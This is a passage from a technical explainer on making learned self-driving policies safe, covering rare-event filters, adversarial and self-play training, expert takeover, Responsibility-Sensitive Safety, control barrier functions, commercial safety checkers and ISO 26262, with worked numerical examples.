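*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, which returns below, gives a good example of such filters, though it uses them to build a test set. Its researchers searched Waymo's public recordings for scenes with any of these features:

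- less than 0.4 seconds to a collision at current speeds
- less than a second between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it
- very hard braking or abrupt changes in acceleration
- paths unlike most others in the data

Tesla proposed another filter, called shadow mode, which compares a human's driving with what the automated system would have done and flags the differences. Liu and Feng found no published details of how it works. Such a comparison can find errors that no one thought to list, but it can't flag a mistake that the human and the system both make.

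Gigaflow's filter, described earlier, does a similar job in simulated driving without needing a definition of a near miss. Its cut-off is 1% of the largest recent gap between the outcome and the value network's prediction. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the filter raised training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second. In a shorter comparison run, the policy trained without the filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on one benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

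All these filters select from events already logged or simulated. Recorded traffic also can't react to the policy, so developers often start a simulation from a recording.

### Adversarial road users

ADV-0, the training method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, starts from recorded scenes and changes what another road user does. Its steps are:

1. A traffic model trained on recorded driving proposes several paths for the other road user.
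2. A quick geometric calculation compares each path with the policy's own recent paths and estimates what return the policy would earn.
3. The method picks one of the proposed paths at random, favouring those with a low estimated return.
4. The policy drives the scene and learns from it by ordinary reinforcement learning.
5. The traffic model learns to propose paths that lower the policy's return, without straying too far from recorded behaviour.

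The cycle repeats, so the attacks change as the policy improves. The ideal distribution of attacks is

$$P^{*}(y)\ \propto\ P_{\text{traffic}}(y)\,e^{-J(y)/\tau}$$

where $P_{\text{traffic}}(y)$ is the probability of path $y$ in normal traffic, $J(y)$ is the policy's return against it, and $\tau$ controls how aggressive the choice is. Suppose a sharp cut-in has a normal probability of 0.1% and leaves the policy with a return of 0, while an ordinary path leaves it with 1. At $\tau=0.1$, the cut-in makes up 96% of training scenes. At $\tau=5$, it makes up 0.12%. In the experiments, 0.1 worked best. Values near zero selected only the worst attacks, which overwhelmed the policy early in training, and a value of 5 hardly targeted its weaknesses.

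The researchers call the selection of paths importance sampling, but they train the policy on the selected scenes without reweighting them to match their normal frequency. The policy therefore learns to drive in traffic more hostile than real traffic.

The researchers compared ADV-0 with three alternatives, averaging the crash rates over six reinforcement learning algorithms. The middle column covers ordinary recorded traffic and four kinds of adversarial traffic. The last column covers the real high-risk scenes that the researchers found with the filters above and kept out of training. In those scenes, the surrounding traffic reacted to the policy.

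| Traffic used in training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes, average of five test settings | Near misses in real high-risk scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 32.0% | 89.5% |
| Simple rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 28.7% | 74.5% |
| CAT, an earlier adversarial method | 18.3% | 27.9% | 83.0% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 24.0% | 63.5% |

ADV-0 had the lowest figure in every column. The improvement on real high-risk scenes matters most, because it shows that the policy learned more than how to beat its own simulated attacker. But the last column measures near misses, not crashes. When surrounding traffic did not react, ADV-0 also did slightly worse than policies trained on rule-based attacks on average time to collision, at 1.53 seconds compared with 1.60.

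Even the best policies crashed in about one recorded scene in six, so these experiments involve much weaker drivers and much more common failures than a commercial fleet does. The method also takes simplified descriptions of traffic as input instead of camera images.

The same paper proves a lower bound on how well the policy will do in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}}\ \ge\ J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D]}$$

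$J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{adv}}$ are the expected returns in real and adversarial traffic, $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, and $D$ measures how far the adversarial traffic departs from the original traffic model. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, the fraction is about 140. The bound is then informative only if the average of $D$ is below about 0.00005, because otherwise the subtracted term is larger than any return the policy could earn. The bound also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which is least certain for the rarest behaviour. The test results are much better evidence for the method than this bound.

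### Expert takeover and generated scenarios

A policy can also practise in unfamiliar situations with an expert ready to take control. In DAgger, described earlier, the expert labels every situation the policy reaches. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the expert only where a model predicts danger. The expert can be a person, a rule-based controller or another trained policy.

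Their method, SAGE, relies on a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next if the car takes a given action. It combines the predicted probability of a safety violation, $\hat c$, with the model's uncertainty, $\hat\sigma$, in a risk score:

$$F=\beta\hat c+(1-\beta)\hat\sigma$$

The expert takes over when $F$ exceeds a threshold, and the threshold falls when recent events have differed from the model's predictions. For example, with $\beta=0.5$, a predicted probability of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.5 give a score of 0.4. If the threshold ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, the policy with this score keeps control in a familiar setting and hands over in a very unfamiliar one. SAGE stores each takeover, and the policy learns to imitate the expert's actions.

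Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on new routes, recorded Waymo scenes, a small ground robot, and scenes in the driving simulator CARLA where pedestrians emerge from hidden positions. They report fewer safety violations than comparison methods, with similar task performance. The danger signal is the weak point because $\hat\sigma$ averages the uncertainty estimates of SAGE's several models and doesn't measure how much the models disagree. If each model assigns high probability to a different outcome, the score can stay low and the expert is never called.

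World models can also generate training scenarios. A developer starts with a recorded scene, adds a hazard such as a pedestrian behind a van, and has the model generate what happens next as the policy drives. Some world models predict only positions and speeds, while others generate camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that generating realistic sensor data slows training dramatically. This limits how many rare events a policy can train on.

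A generated crash is also only as reliable as what the model has learned about crashes. If the model learned from logs in which no car ever skidded on spilled diesel, its version of such a skid is a guess. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulation of other drivers can mislead developers by making a policy seem safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Self-play at scale

Gigaflow is the most serious challenge to the 2016 argument. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues optimised expected return, put no hard constraints on the policy's actions, and reported more than three million kilometres between incidents in simulation. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving. At the current US rate, that much human driving would result in about 11 deaths, so the run was long enough to include crashes as rare as fatal ones, provided the simulator could produce them.

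The penalty for a collision was far smaller than the 2016 rule would require. Reaching a waypoint earned 1 point. A collision subtracted between 0 and 3 points, a weight drawn at random for each road user, plus 0.1 points for each metre per second of speed. The largest penalty at 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour) was therefore 5 points. The reported incident rate corresponds to about one ten-mile trip in 190,000, so the rule would require a penalty far above 190,000.

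A small penalty can work partly because many crashes bring no benefit. The policies trained for Tartu in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* also had randomly weighted penalties, including one for hitting the edge of the road. Vehicles with very low weights for this penalty left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, made no difference. In the earlier break-even formula, the gain from leaving the road was close to zero, so almost any penalty exceeded it.

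Under the Gigaflow reward, some very bad risks would still be worth taking on a real road. A moving vehicle earns up to 0.0025 points per second. A one-in-100,000 risk of a 5-point collision lowers the expected reward by 0.00005 points, one-fiftieth as much. Unless a crash also loses a lot of later reward, the policy should accept that risk to avoid a one-second stop. The long interval between incidents suggests that such trade-offs were uncommon in the predictable, cautious traffic of the test, which fits the earlier result on penalties under deterministic motion. In real traffic, there are many more chances to save a second by taking a small risk.

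The training traffic was also far more dangerous than real traffic. Some simulated drivers had almost no penalty for collisions, and a few drove against the flow. Up to 5% of road users occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random. Traffic lights were off in a fifth of all training episodes. Gigaflow still optimises average performance, but over traffic in which danger is common.

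The policy also performed well in other simulators. On nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system, although it had never trained on recorded driving. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other vehicles running red lights.

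Gigaflow therefore shows that, at least in a simulator, a low accident rate does not always require an enormous penalty. It also shows that optimising an average can produce very few crashes if dangerous situations are common in training. It does not show how well a policy handles dangers that the simulator lacks.

Later attempts have had mixed results. The Tartu policies scored about 30 out of 100 on a set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93. The Tartu effort was much smaller, with policies about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and at most 630 years of simulated experience. The better of the two policies hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but lost points for breaking traffic rules and leaving the planned route.

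Self-play, in which a policy drives among copies of itself, may not be essential. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that controls only its own car with versions that also control up to ten surrounding vehicles. The self-play versions had no consistent advantage, even though they trained for twice as many updates. Self-play may still matter in denser traffic, such as Gigaflow's 150 vehicles. But the comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning in varied, reactive traffic, whether or not self-play generates that traffic.

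### From the simulator to the road

Gigaflow's benchmark results show that some driving skills carry over to unfamiliar maps. Its policy drove well on layouts from real cities after training only on synthetic maps, which *TerraZero* (2026) points out as a limitation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on a new city's map to adapt a policy before anyone has recorded human driving there.

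Differences in how vehicles respond to controls can undo this. The Tartu researchers varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training, without giving the policy the values. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. This failure occurred in a move between two simulators, without the added differences of real tyres or wet roads.

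Human behaviour is harder to vary in this way, because no one knows the full range. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work well among copies of the policy but are incompatible with people. In the collision-free intersection tests for Tartu, for example, the car on the main road gave way in 59% of 63 encounters with a car approaching from a side road with a stop line. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one case.

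The policy also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. The Tartu researchers suggest adding specific rewards or human examples for such behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) uses human examples, rewarding a policy in self-play for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human traffic. This makes the policy easier for people to predict, but recordings of human driving contain few emergencies, so they show little about how people act in one.

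Simulator errors become more important as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that, once real mistakes had become rare, software bugs caused most of the remaining recorded collisions and road departures. Some vehicles appeared to leave the road because of gaps less than a millimetre wide between neighbouring lanes on the map. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the incidents and fixed the bugs. This process reveals bugs that create false crashes, but it misses bugs that let a vehicle pass safely through a real hazard, because no incident occurs.

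Another large gap is perception, which Gigaflow largely leaves out. To address it, Rowe and colleagues first train a teacher by self-play on simplified traffic data. A student then learns from the teacher using simple rendered images in which every road user is a box, while copies of the student control all the traffic. Finally, they adapt the student's perception to real camera images and leave its planning unchanged.

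In HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic images, the self-play student had an average driving score of 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of planner trained on human driving. Most of the gain came from scenes of medium difficulty, where it scored 51.9 compared with 34.6. In the most extreme scenes it did considerably worse than the other planner, scoring 21.6 compared with 32.5.

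## Fixed safety limits around a learned policy

Fixed limits outside the policy can cover dangers that its data or simulator lacks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built their 2016 design around such limits.

### Learned desires and an unlearned planner

The 2016 design splits the driving policy in two. A neural network chooses what the authors call desires, and a conventional planner with no learned parameters turns these into a path. Their example is a double merge, in which traffic arrives from the left and the right and some cars on each side need to cross to the other. The desires consist of:

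- a target speed
- one of seven positions across the road, each either the centre of a lane or the line between two lanes
- a label for every other vehicle, which is "give way", "take way" or "offset" (keep clear of it)

With ten other vehicles, there are more than 400,000 combinations of position and labels, so the network makes a series of small choices instead. It chooses whether to change lanes, then whether to go, wait or edge towards the line, then whether to speed up or slow down, and finally labels the vehicles one by one. Splitting the decision also reduces noise in training, because the network can learn some of these choices from two or three seconds of driving instead of the full 25.

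The planner gives each possible path a cost for departing from the desires. For a vehicle labelled "give way", the car should reach the point where their paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle:

$$\text{cost}=\max\{0,\ 0.5-(t_{\text{own}}-t_{\text{other}})\}$$

If the other vehicle arrives after 0.2 seconds and the car after 0.6, the penalty is 0.1. The planner adds up the penalties for speed, position and every vehicle, and picks the path with the lowest total that satisfies the hard constraints on leaving the roadway and approaching other vehicles.

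If the network wrongly labels a fast lorry "take way", the planner ranks paths that get ahead of the lorry more highly, but it still discards any that come too close to it. As long as the planner has predicted the lorry's movement correctly, the network's mistake makes the drive less comfortable or slower but does not cause a crash.

The paper's merging trial included ten rounds of self-play. The paper presents the results as videos, without collision rates, so the trial shows that the two parts can work together but not how safe the combination is.

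The planned paths were also only one second long. At the example's speed of 16 m/s, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs four seconds and 32 metres to stop. So a path can satisfy every constraint for one second and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash in the next second.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, addressed this problem with the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, which replaces the search through possible futures with a condition the car can check now. They also began calling safe driving decisions "nominal safety" and kept "functional safety" for its ISO 26262 sense.

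RSS does not promise that a car will never be in a crash. A car boxed in on all sides can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. The aim is that the car never causes a crash, according to a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. The model has five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
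4. Be careful where the view is blocked.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule leads to a formula for the safe following distance. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at the lowest rate the model requires of it. The distance that prevents a collision is

$$d_{\min}=\max\Big\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\Big\}$$

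Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration, $b_r$ is its minimum braking and $b_f$ is the front car's maximum braking. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 miles an hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². Then

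$$d_{\min}=10+0.375+\frac{21.5^2}{8}-\frac{20^2}{16}\approx 10.4+57.8-25=43.2\ \text{metres}$$

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Response time is one second | 63 m |
| Rear car can brake at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| Rear car can brake only at 2 m/s² | 101 m |

RSS defines a similar distance for sideways movement. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, because two cars side by side in separate lanes are close but not in danger. When a situation becomes dangerous, the car must make a "proper response", which for a following car means braking at $b_r$ or harder after the response time.

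The proof that this is enough is by induction. The car starts at a standstill or in a situation that is not dangerous. If the next moment is not dangerous either, the car does not have to change anything. If it is dangerous, the car was at a safe distance just before, which left enough room for the proper response. That response prevents a collision unless someone else has broken the rules. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the car never has to examine the distant future. It can also check each nearby vehicle separately, because braking both forwards and sideways satisfies all the constraints together.

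If every road user followed the rules, there would be no crashes. In mixed traffic, the theorem gives a weaker guarantee, that the car will not be responsible for a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a child who runs out from behind a parked car. To rule out any collision, the car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even five metres to the side of the parked cars, which they regard as too defensive. Under their rule, the car isn't responsible if it brakes properly once the child is visible and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the child's.

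With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², their formula then permits about 4.6 m/s at a distance of five metres and 2.5 m/s at two metres. These speeds are low, but a car that obeys the rule can still hit the child. A car that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind has not broken the following-distance rule either, as long as it brakes no harder than the model allows.

### Control barrier functions and reachability

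RSS needs a separate rule for each type of encounter. Other safety filters start from a mathematical description of how the vehicles move.

A control barrier function, $h(x)$, measures how far a state $x$ is from danger. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{d}{dt}h(x)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must shrink more slowly as it runs out, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all. For a computer that acts in steps, a common version is

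$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, a margin of 10 may fall to 8 in the next step and to 6.4 in the one after, but never below zero. A car that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, a property called forward invariance. This holds if the model of motion is correct and the car always has an available action that meets the condition.

In the filter that Li and colleagues placed around their CVaR policy, $h$ for each nearby vehicle is the squared distance to it minus the square of a required distance. At every step, the filter changes the policy's acceleration and steering as little as needed to satisfy the condition for all vehicles and road edges, and leaves them unchanged if they already satisfy it.

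The calculation assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. The filter adds the output of a small neural network to correct for errors in its model, so it is partly learned. It also relaxes the condition when the policy's uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, which covers most driving. At the boundary, the relaxed condition can allow $h$ to become negative, so the proof of forward invariance no longer strictly applies, though the required distance includes a buffer that may absorb small breaches.

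Reachability analysis works out which states are already lost. In simplified form, it calculates

$$V(x)=\max_{\text{car}}\ \min_{\text{others}}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ \ell(x_t)$$

where $\ell$ is the gap to the nearest obstacle. The car acts to keep its smallest future gap as large as possible, and other road users do whatever reduces it most, within assumed limits. If $V(x)$ is positive, the car has a way to avoid contact no matter what the others do within those limits. The learned policy can drive while $V$ is comfortably positive, and the filter takes over with the best avoiding action when $V$ approaches zero.

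A car approaching a stationary lorry at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop if it can brake at 4 m/s². If it is 45 metres away and has no room to swerve, a collision is already unavoidable, although the road between them is clear. The RSS formula similarly calculates the safe distance between two cars in one lane.

Reachability analysis is more general, but computation limits it. In a discussion of planning, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use six numbers to describe one vehicle's position, speed and acceleration in two directions. With only ten possible values for each number, one vehicle has a million states and two vehicles have a trillion joint states. Engineers therefore usually simplify the motion, consider one other vehicle at a time, or check only whether a planned path enters any area that others could reach in the next few seconds.

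### Checkers in commercial systems

Several companies now combine a large learned planner with a separate checker. Waymo describes its checker as an independent onboard layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision.

Waymo calls its checker "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not a short list of hand-written rules, even though the limits may be fixed. In the design Waymo described in December 2025, the component that generates the paths also produces signals for checking them, so an error in that component could affect both a path and its check. Waymo's posts don't include the checker's rules or how often it intervenes.

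NVIDIA keeps the two parts further apart. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a classical system that uses NVIDIA's Halos safety platform runs alongside the end-to-end network as a backup and a guardrail. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the full system. Mobileye, where RSS originated, still assigns safety to a separate layer.

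Other developers rely more heavily on a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks, which the companies say can reason like humans. Their cars may still have some fixed limits.

One argument for this approach is that rules need well-defined inputs. A rule about following distance needs a vehicle's position and speed, but a network can respond to smoke, a flock of birds or a driver's gesture without first representing it as an object in a list. Waymo partly agrees, since it wants data, rather than "brittle human priors", to determine what is relevant.

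Waymo draws a different conclusion about the final check. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried "pure end-to-end systems" and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale of its operations. Waymo has more driverless experience than its rivals, which makes the claim somewhat more credible, but it has not published the comparison. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with a long head start.

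### What the guarantee depends on

A safety filter can make one source of crashes much less important. If its assumptions hold, a strange or reckless proposal from the learned policy cannot cause a crash, however rare the situation. Leaving aside faults in the car itself, the remaining risk comes from failed assumptions:

$$P(\text{crash})\ \le\ P(\text{wrong perception})+P(\text{others exceed limits})+P(\text{no rule covers the hazard})$$

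This bound alone can show that a car matches the human fatality rate only if the three probabilities add up to no more than about one in nine million per ten-mile trip. If they were equal, each could be at most one in 27 million. This requirement is stricter than necessary, since most lapses do not end in a crash, let alone a fatal one. But all three are probabilities of rare events, and a proof about braking distances gives no information about any of them.

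#### Other road users

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, states that no car can ensure its future safety without assumptions about other vehicles. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) likewise notes that the proofs require all traffic participants, not only the automated car, to meet certain constraints.

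In the earlier example, the car follows at exactly 43.2 metres, but now the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8. In the worst case covered by the formula, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 6.3 m/s, or 14 miles an hour. By the model's definitions, the front driver is responsible. The assumed limits do leave some slack, because the rear car would have stopped in time if it had braked at 5 m/s² instead of the required 4.

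*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many other ways the assumptions can fail. A lorry can slide backwards down an icy hill, a boulder can stop the car in front almost at once, and another car can cut in, or swerve away and reveal a stationary vehicle. The car's own brakes may overheat or get wet. Two cars on the same stretch of snowy road can have different grip if one has its tyres in a cleared track and the other is slightly to the side.

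#### Perception

If the car in the example overestimates the gap by five metres, it collides at the same 6.3 m/s, even when the driver in front stays within the assumed limits. If it does not detect the car in front at all, it never applies the formula.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond to this with redundancy. They aim for one fatality in a billion hours. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensing, because at least two independent subsystems detect each object. If each subsystem misses something dangerous in one hour out of 30,000, and the misses are independent, both fail in one hour out of 900 million. But if 1% of the misses have a shared cause, such as dense fog, both fail in about one hour out of three million, 300 times as often.

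A filter that uses the same perception system as the policy lacks even this protection. If that system wrongly reports an empty lane, the policy proposes to move into it and the filter allows the move.

Engineers can add checks on the perception itself. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a small program that monitors a neural network for detecting pedestrians in the CARLA simulator. The program checks that the network detects any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared.

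In the two failures the monitor missed, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor had no rule about wrong labels. Yang and Wang propose adding one, but their rule compares the network's label with the pedestrian's true identity, which is available only in simulation. A real car would need a second source of information, such as another sensor or the object's movement.

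The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If each alarm triggered an emergency stop, a rate near that would make the car unusable and endanger the traffic behind it.

#### The rules themselves

The missed statue was also a hazard that no rule covered. In RSS, even a rule for a familiar hazard can have a gap. Koopman and colleagues confirmed the following-distance formula for common situations but found that it could miss collisions that happen while the cars are still braking. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car might. If the rear car has much better brakes, its calculated stopping point can be behind the front car's, yet the two can still collide before they stop.

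If two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the front car can brake at about 3 m/s² and the rear car at about 10 m/s², the original formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car may still be accelerating during its response time while the front car slows down, so it needs about 1.4 metres to avoid contact. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case as part of a joint effort to check and improve the model. Two of the three worked for a safety company and the third for Intel, which then owned Mobileye and funded the research. One advantage of explicit rules is that other engineers can find and correct an error, as they did here, without retraining anything.

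Another problem, raised in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that the RSS rules use equations of motion and definitions of responsibility but are not written in a formal logic, so engineers cannot systematically derive what the rules together imply. The paper translates them into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The translation can help reveal unexpected consequences of the rules, but not a hazard that their authors never considered.

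### How much progress the limits cost

Engineers can choose more pessimistic assumptions for safety, but the car then drives more slowly or keeps larger gaps. At 20 m/s, the 43.2-metre distance is a gap of about 2.2 seconds. If every car is five metres long and keeps this distance, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour, compared with about 2,900 with one-second gaps.

For cars travelling at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated how the safe distance changes with both cars' braking ability. They give braking in units of g, or 9.8 m/s², and assume the worst values within each range. The table shows part of their results, in metres:

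| Front car's maximum braking | Own braking 0.05–0.1 g | Own braking 0.3–0.4 g | Own braking 0.6–1.0 g | Own braking above 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621 | 26 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 | 100 | 41 | 17 |
| Above 1 g | 727 | 132 | 72 | 49 |

The largest following distance, 727 metres, is for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. No one would accept a car that kept that distance on a dry summer road, so using a single worst case for all conditions is useless in practice.

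Experiments with other filters show the same tension. At the simulated junctions of Li and colleagues, the filter reduced violations but left more trips frozen. The researchers also tested three earlier methods. QPSL replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that is safe under a linear approximation. USL also corrects unsafe actions, while Recovery RL hands control to a backup policy when the estimated danger passes a threshold. The dense left turns had more traffic than the policies' training scenarios.

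| Method | Violations, mixed routes | Frozen, mixed routes | Violations, dense left turns | Frozen, dense left turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no filter | 21.1% | 3.5% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| QPSL | 22.5% | 0.2% | 36.1% | 0.6% |
| Recovery RL | 15.0% | 42.0% | 15.8% | 47.3% |
| USL | 11.5% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| CVaR policy with barrier filter | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

QPSL was no safer than a policy without a filter, which Li and colleagues attribute to its inaccurate approximation. Recovery RL was safer than plain SAC but ran out of time on more than two-fifths of its trips. A filter that estimates danger poorly can therefore be too permissive or too cautious. The methods differ in how they train the underlying policy, so the table does not isolate the effect of the filters. None of them uses RSS, and results from simulated junctions are weak evidence of how often a commercial checker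 brakes unnecessarily.

The 2017 RSS paper sought a model that was "useful" as well as sound, and argued that it permits normal driving because, with reasonable parameters, ordinary manoeuvres stay far from the limits. *Vision Zero* (2019), by the same three researchers, maintains this view and extends the proof to other ways of braking. The original response suits a robot that can brake sharply as soon as the distance becomes unsafe. The newer version can start gently and limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so it also suits systems that assist human drivers. The formal guarantee still applies only when all road users comply with RSS.

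Engineers can also make the safety rules less cautious by allowing the car more kinds of response. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* notes that the rules can sacrifice comfort and progress, and that they become less conservative if the car may swerve as well as brake.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive, into many small parts. One part might cover flat, dry motorways and another icy hills. Each part has its own limits on braking and grip, and therefore its own safety proof and following distance. The car switches between parts as conditions change, and slows down before a bridge in freezing weather even if it has not detected ice.

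The same approach can deal with hidden pedestrians. If cars assumed that a child was about to run out from behind every parked vehicle, traffic would stop. Koopman and colleagues would let the car treat this as unlikely in the middle of the night, more likely when children are nearby, and very likely when a ball rolls into the street. This makes the limits practical, but the car has to estimate probabilities to choose which limits apply. If it fails to detect a patch of ice and selects the dry-road limits, it can't stop in time, even though the proof for dry roads is still valid.

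## Why functional safety standards are hard to apply to learned driving

A carmaker that puts a learned policy on the road has to convince an assessor, a regulator or perhaps a court that the whole system is acceptably safe, including the perception that any safety filter relies on. Engineers usually base this argument on ISO 26262, which assumes that people can specify what each component should do and then check that it does it.

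### How ISO 26262 works

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. They list the ways a function could malfunction, combine each with a driving situation, and rate the result on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe them as follows:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that a person may not survive)
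- exposure, from E1 (the situation is very unlikely) to E4 (it is very likely)
- controllability, from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (they can hardly avoid it or can't avoid it at all)

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard sets out the levels in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result, provided none is zero. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, which means ordinary quality control is enough.

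If a car fails to stop for a pedestrian in a city, the severity is S3 and the exposure is E4. In a driverless car nobody can step in, so the controllability is C3 and the level is D. If an attentive driver could easily brake, the controllability is C1 and the level drops to B. The same software therefore needs much stronger evidence when there is no driver.

The engineers then turn the hazard into a safety goal, such as "the car shall stop for a pedestrian in its path", and break the goal down into requirements for the system, the software and each unit of code. Each step has a corresponding test. One unit might calculate how hard to brake from the speed $v$ and the distance $d$, using $v^2/2d$. At 15 m/s and 20 metres, the answer should be about 5.6 m/s². A reviewer can read the code, notice that it fails when $d$ is zero, and trace every line back to the safety goal.

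The integrity level determines how thorough this work has to be. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) count 75 software techniques that the standard recommends more or less strongly depending on the level. At levels C and D, the standard highly recommends software that can keep working in a reduced form after an error, but it highly recommends independent parallel versions of the software only at level D.

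### Random hardware faults and systematic failures

ISO 26262 treats random hardware failures differently from design errors. A memory chip may fail because a connection wears out or radiation flips a bit. Nobody can predict which chip will fail or when, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from large numbers of identical parts, so the standard sets numerical targets. At level D, random hardware failures that violate a safety goal should occur less than once in 100 million hours, which is three billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Duplicating a part greatly reduces the risk, because two chips seldom fail at the same moment.

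A programming error is a systematic failure. If a programmer types "greater than" instead of "less than", every car has the mistake and repeats it whenever the same conditions recur. A second processor running the same program gives the same wrong answer. The standard sets no failure rate for software. It relies instead on the development process, with more reviews, analysis and testing at higher levels.

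A rare error in a learned policy is also systematic. With the same parameters and the same input, the network makes the same mistake, unless its designers have added randomness. But nobody can find the mistake by reading billions of parameters, so developers run the policy in many situations and count the failures. They are estimating

$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$, and $F(x)$ is 1 if the policy fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. Training fixes $F$. The chance element comes from the traffic.

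A policy's measured failure rate holds only for the mix of situations in which it was measured. Suppose a policy never stops for people in bulky costumes after dark. If it meets one on one trip in ten million, its failure rate looks excellent. In a city at carnival time, it might meet one on one trip in ten thousand, and its failure rate would be a thousand times as high even though nothing in the car had changed.

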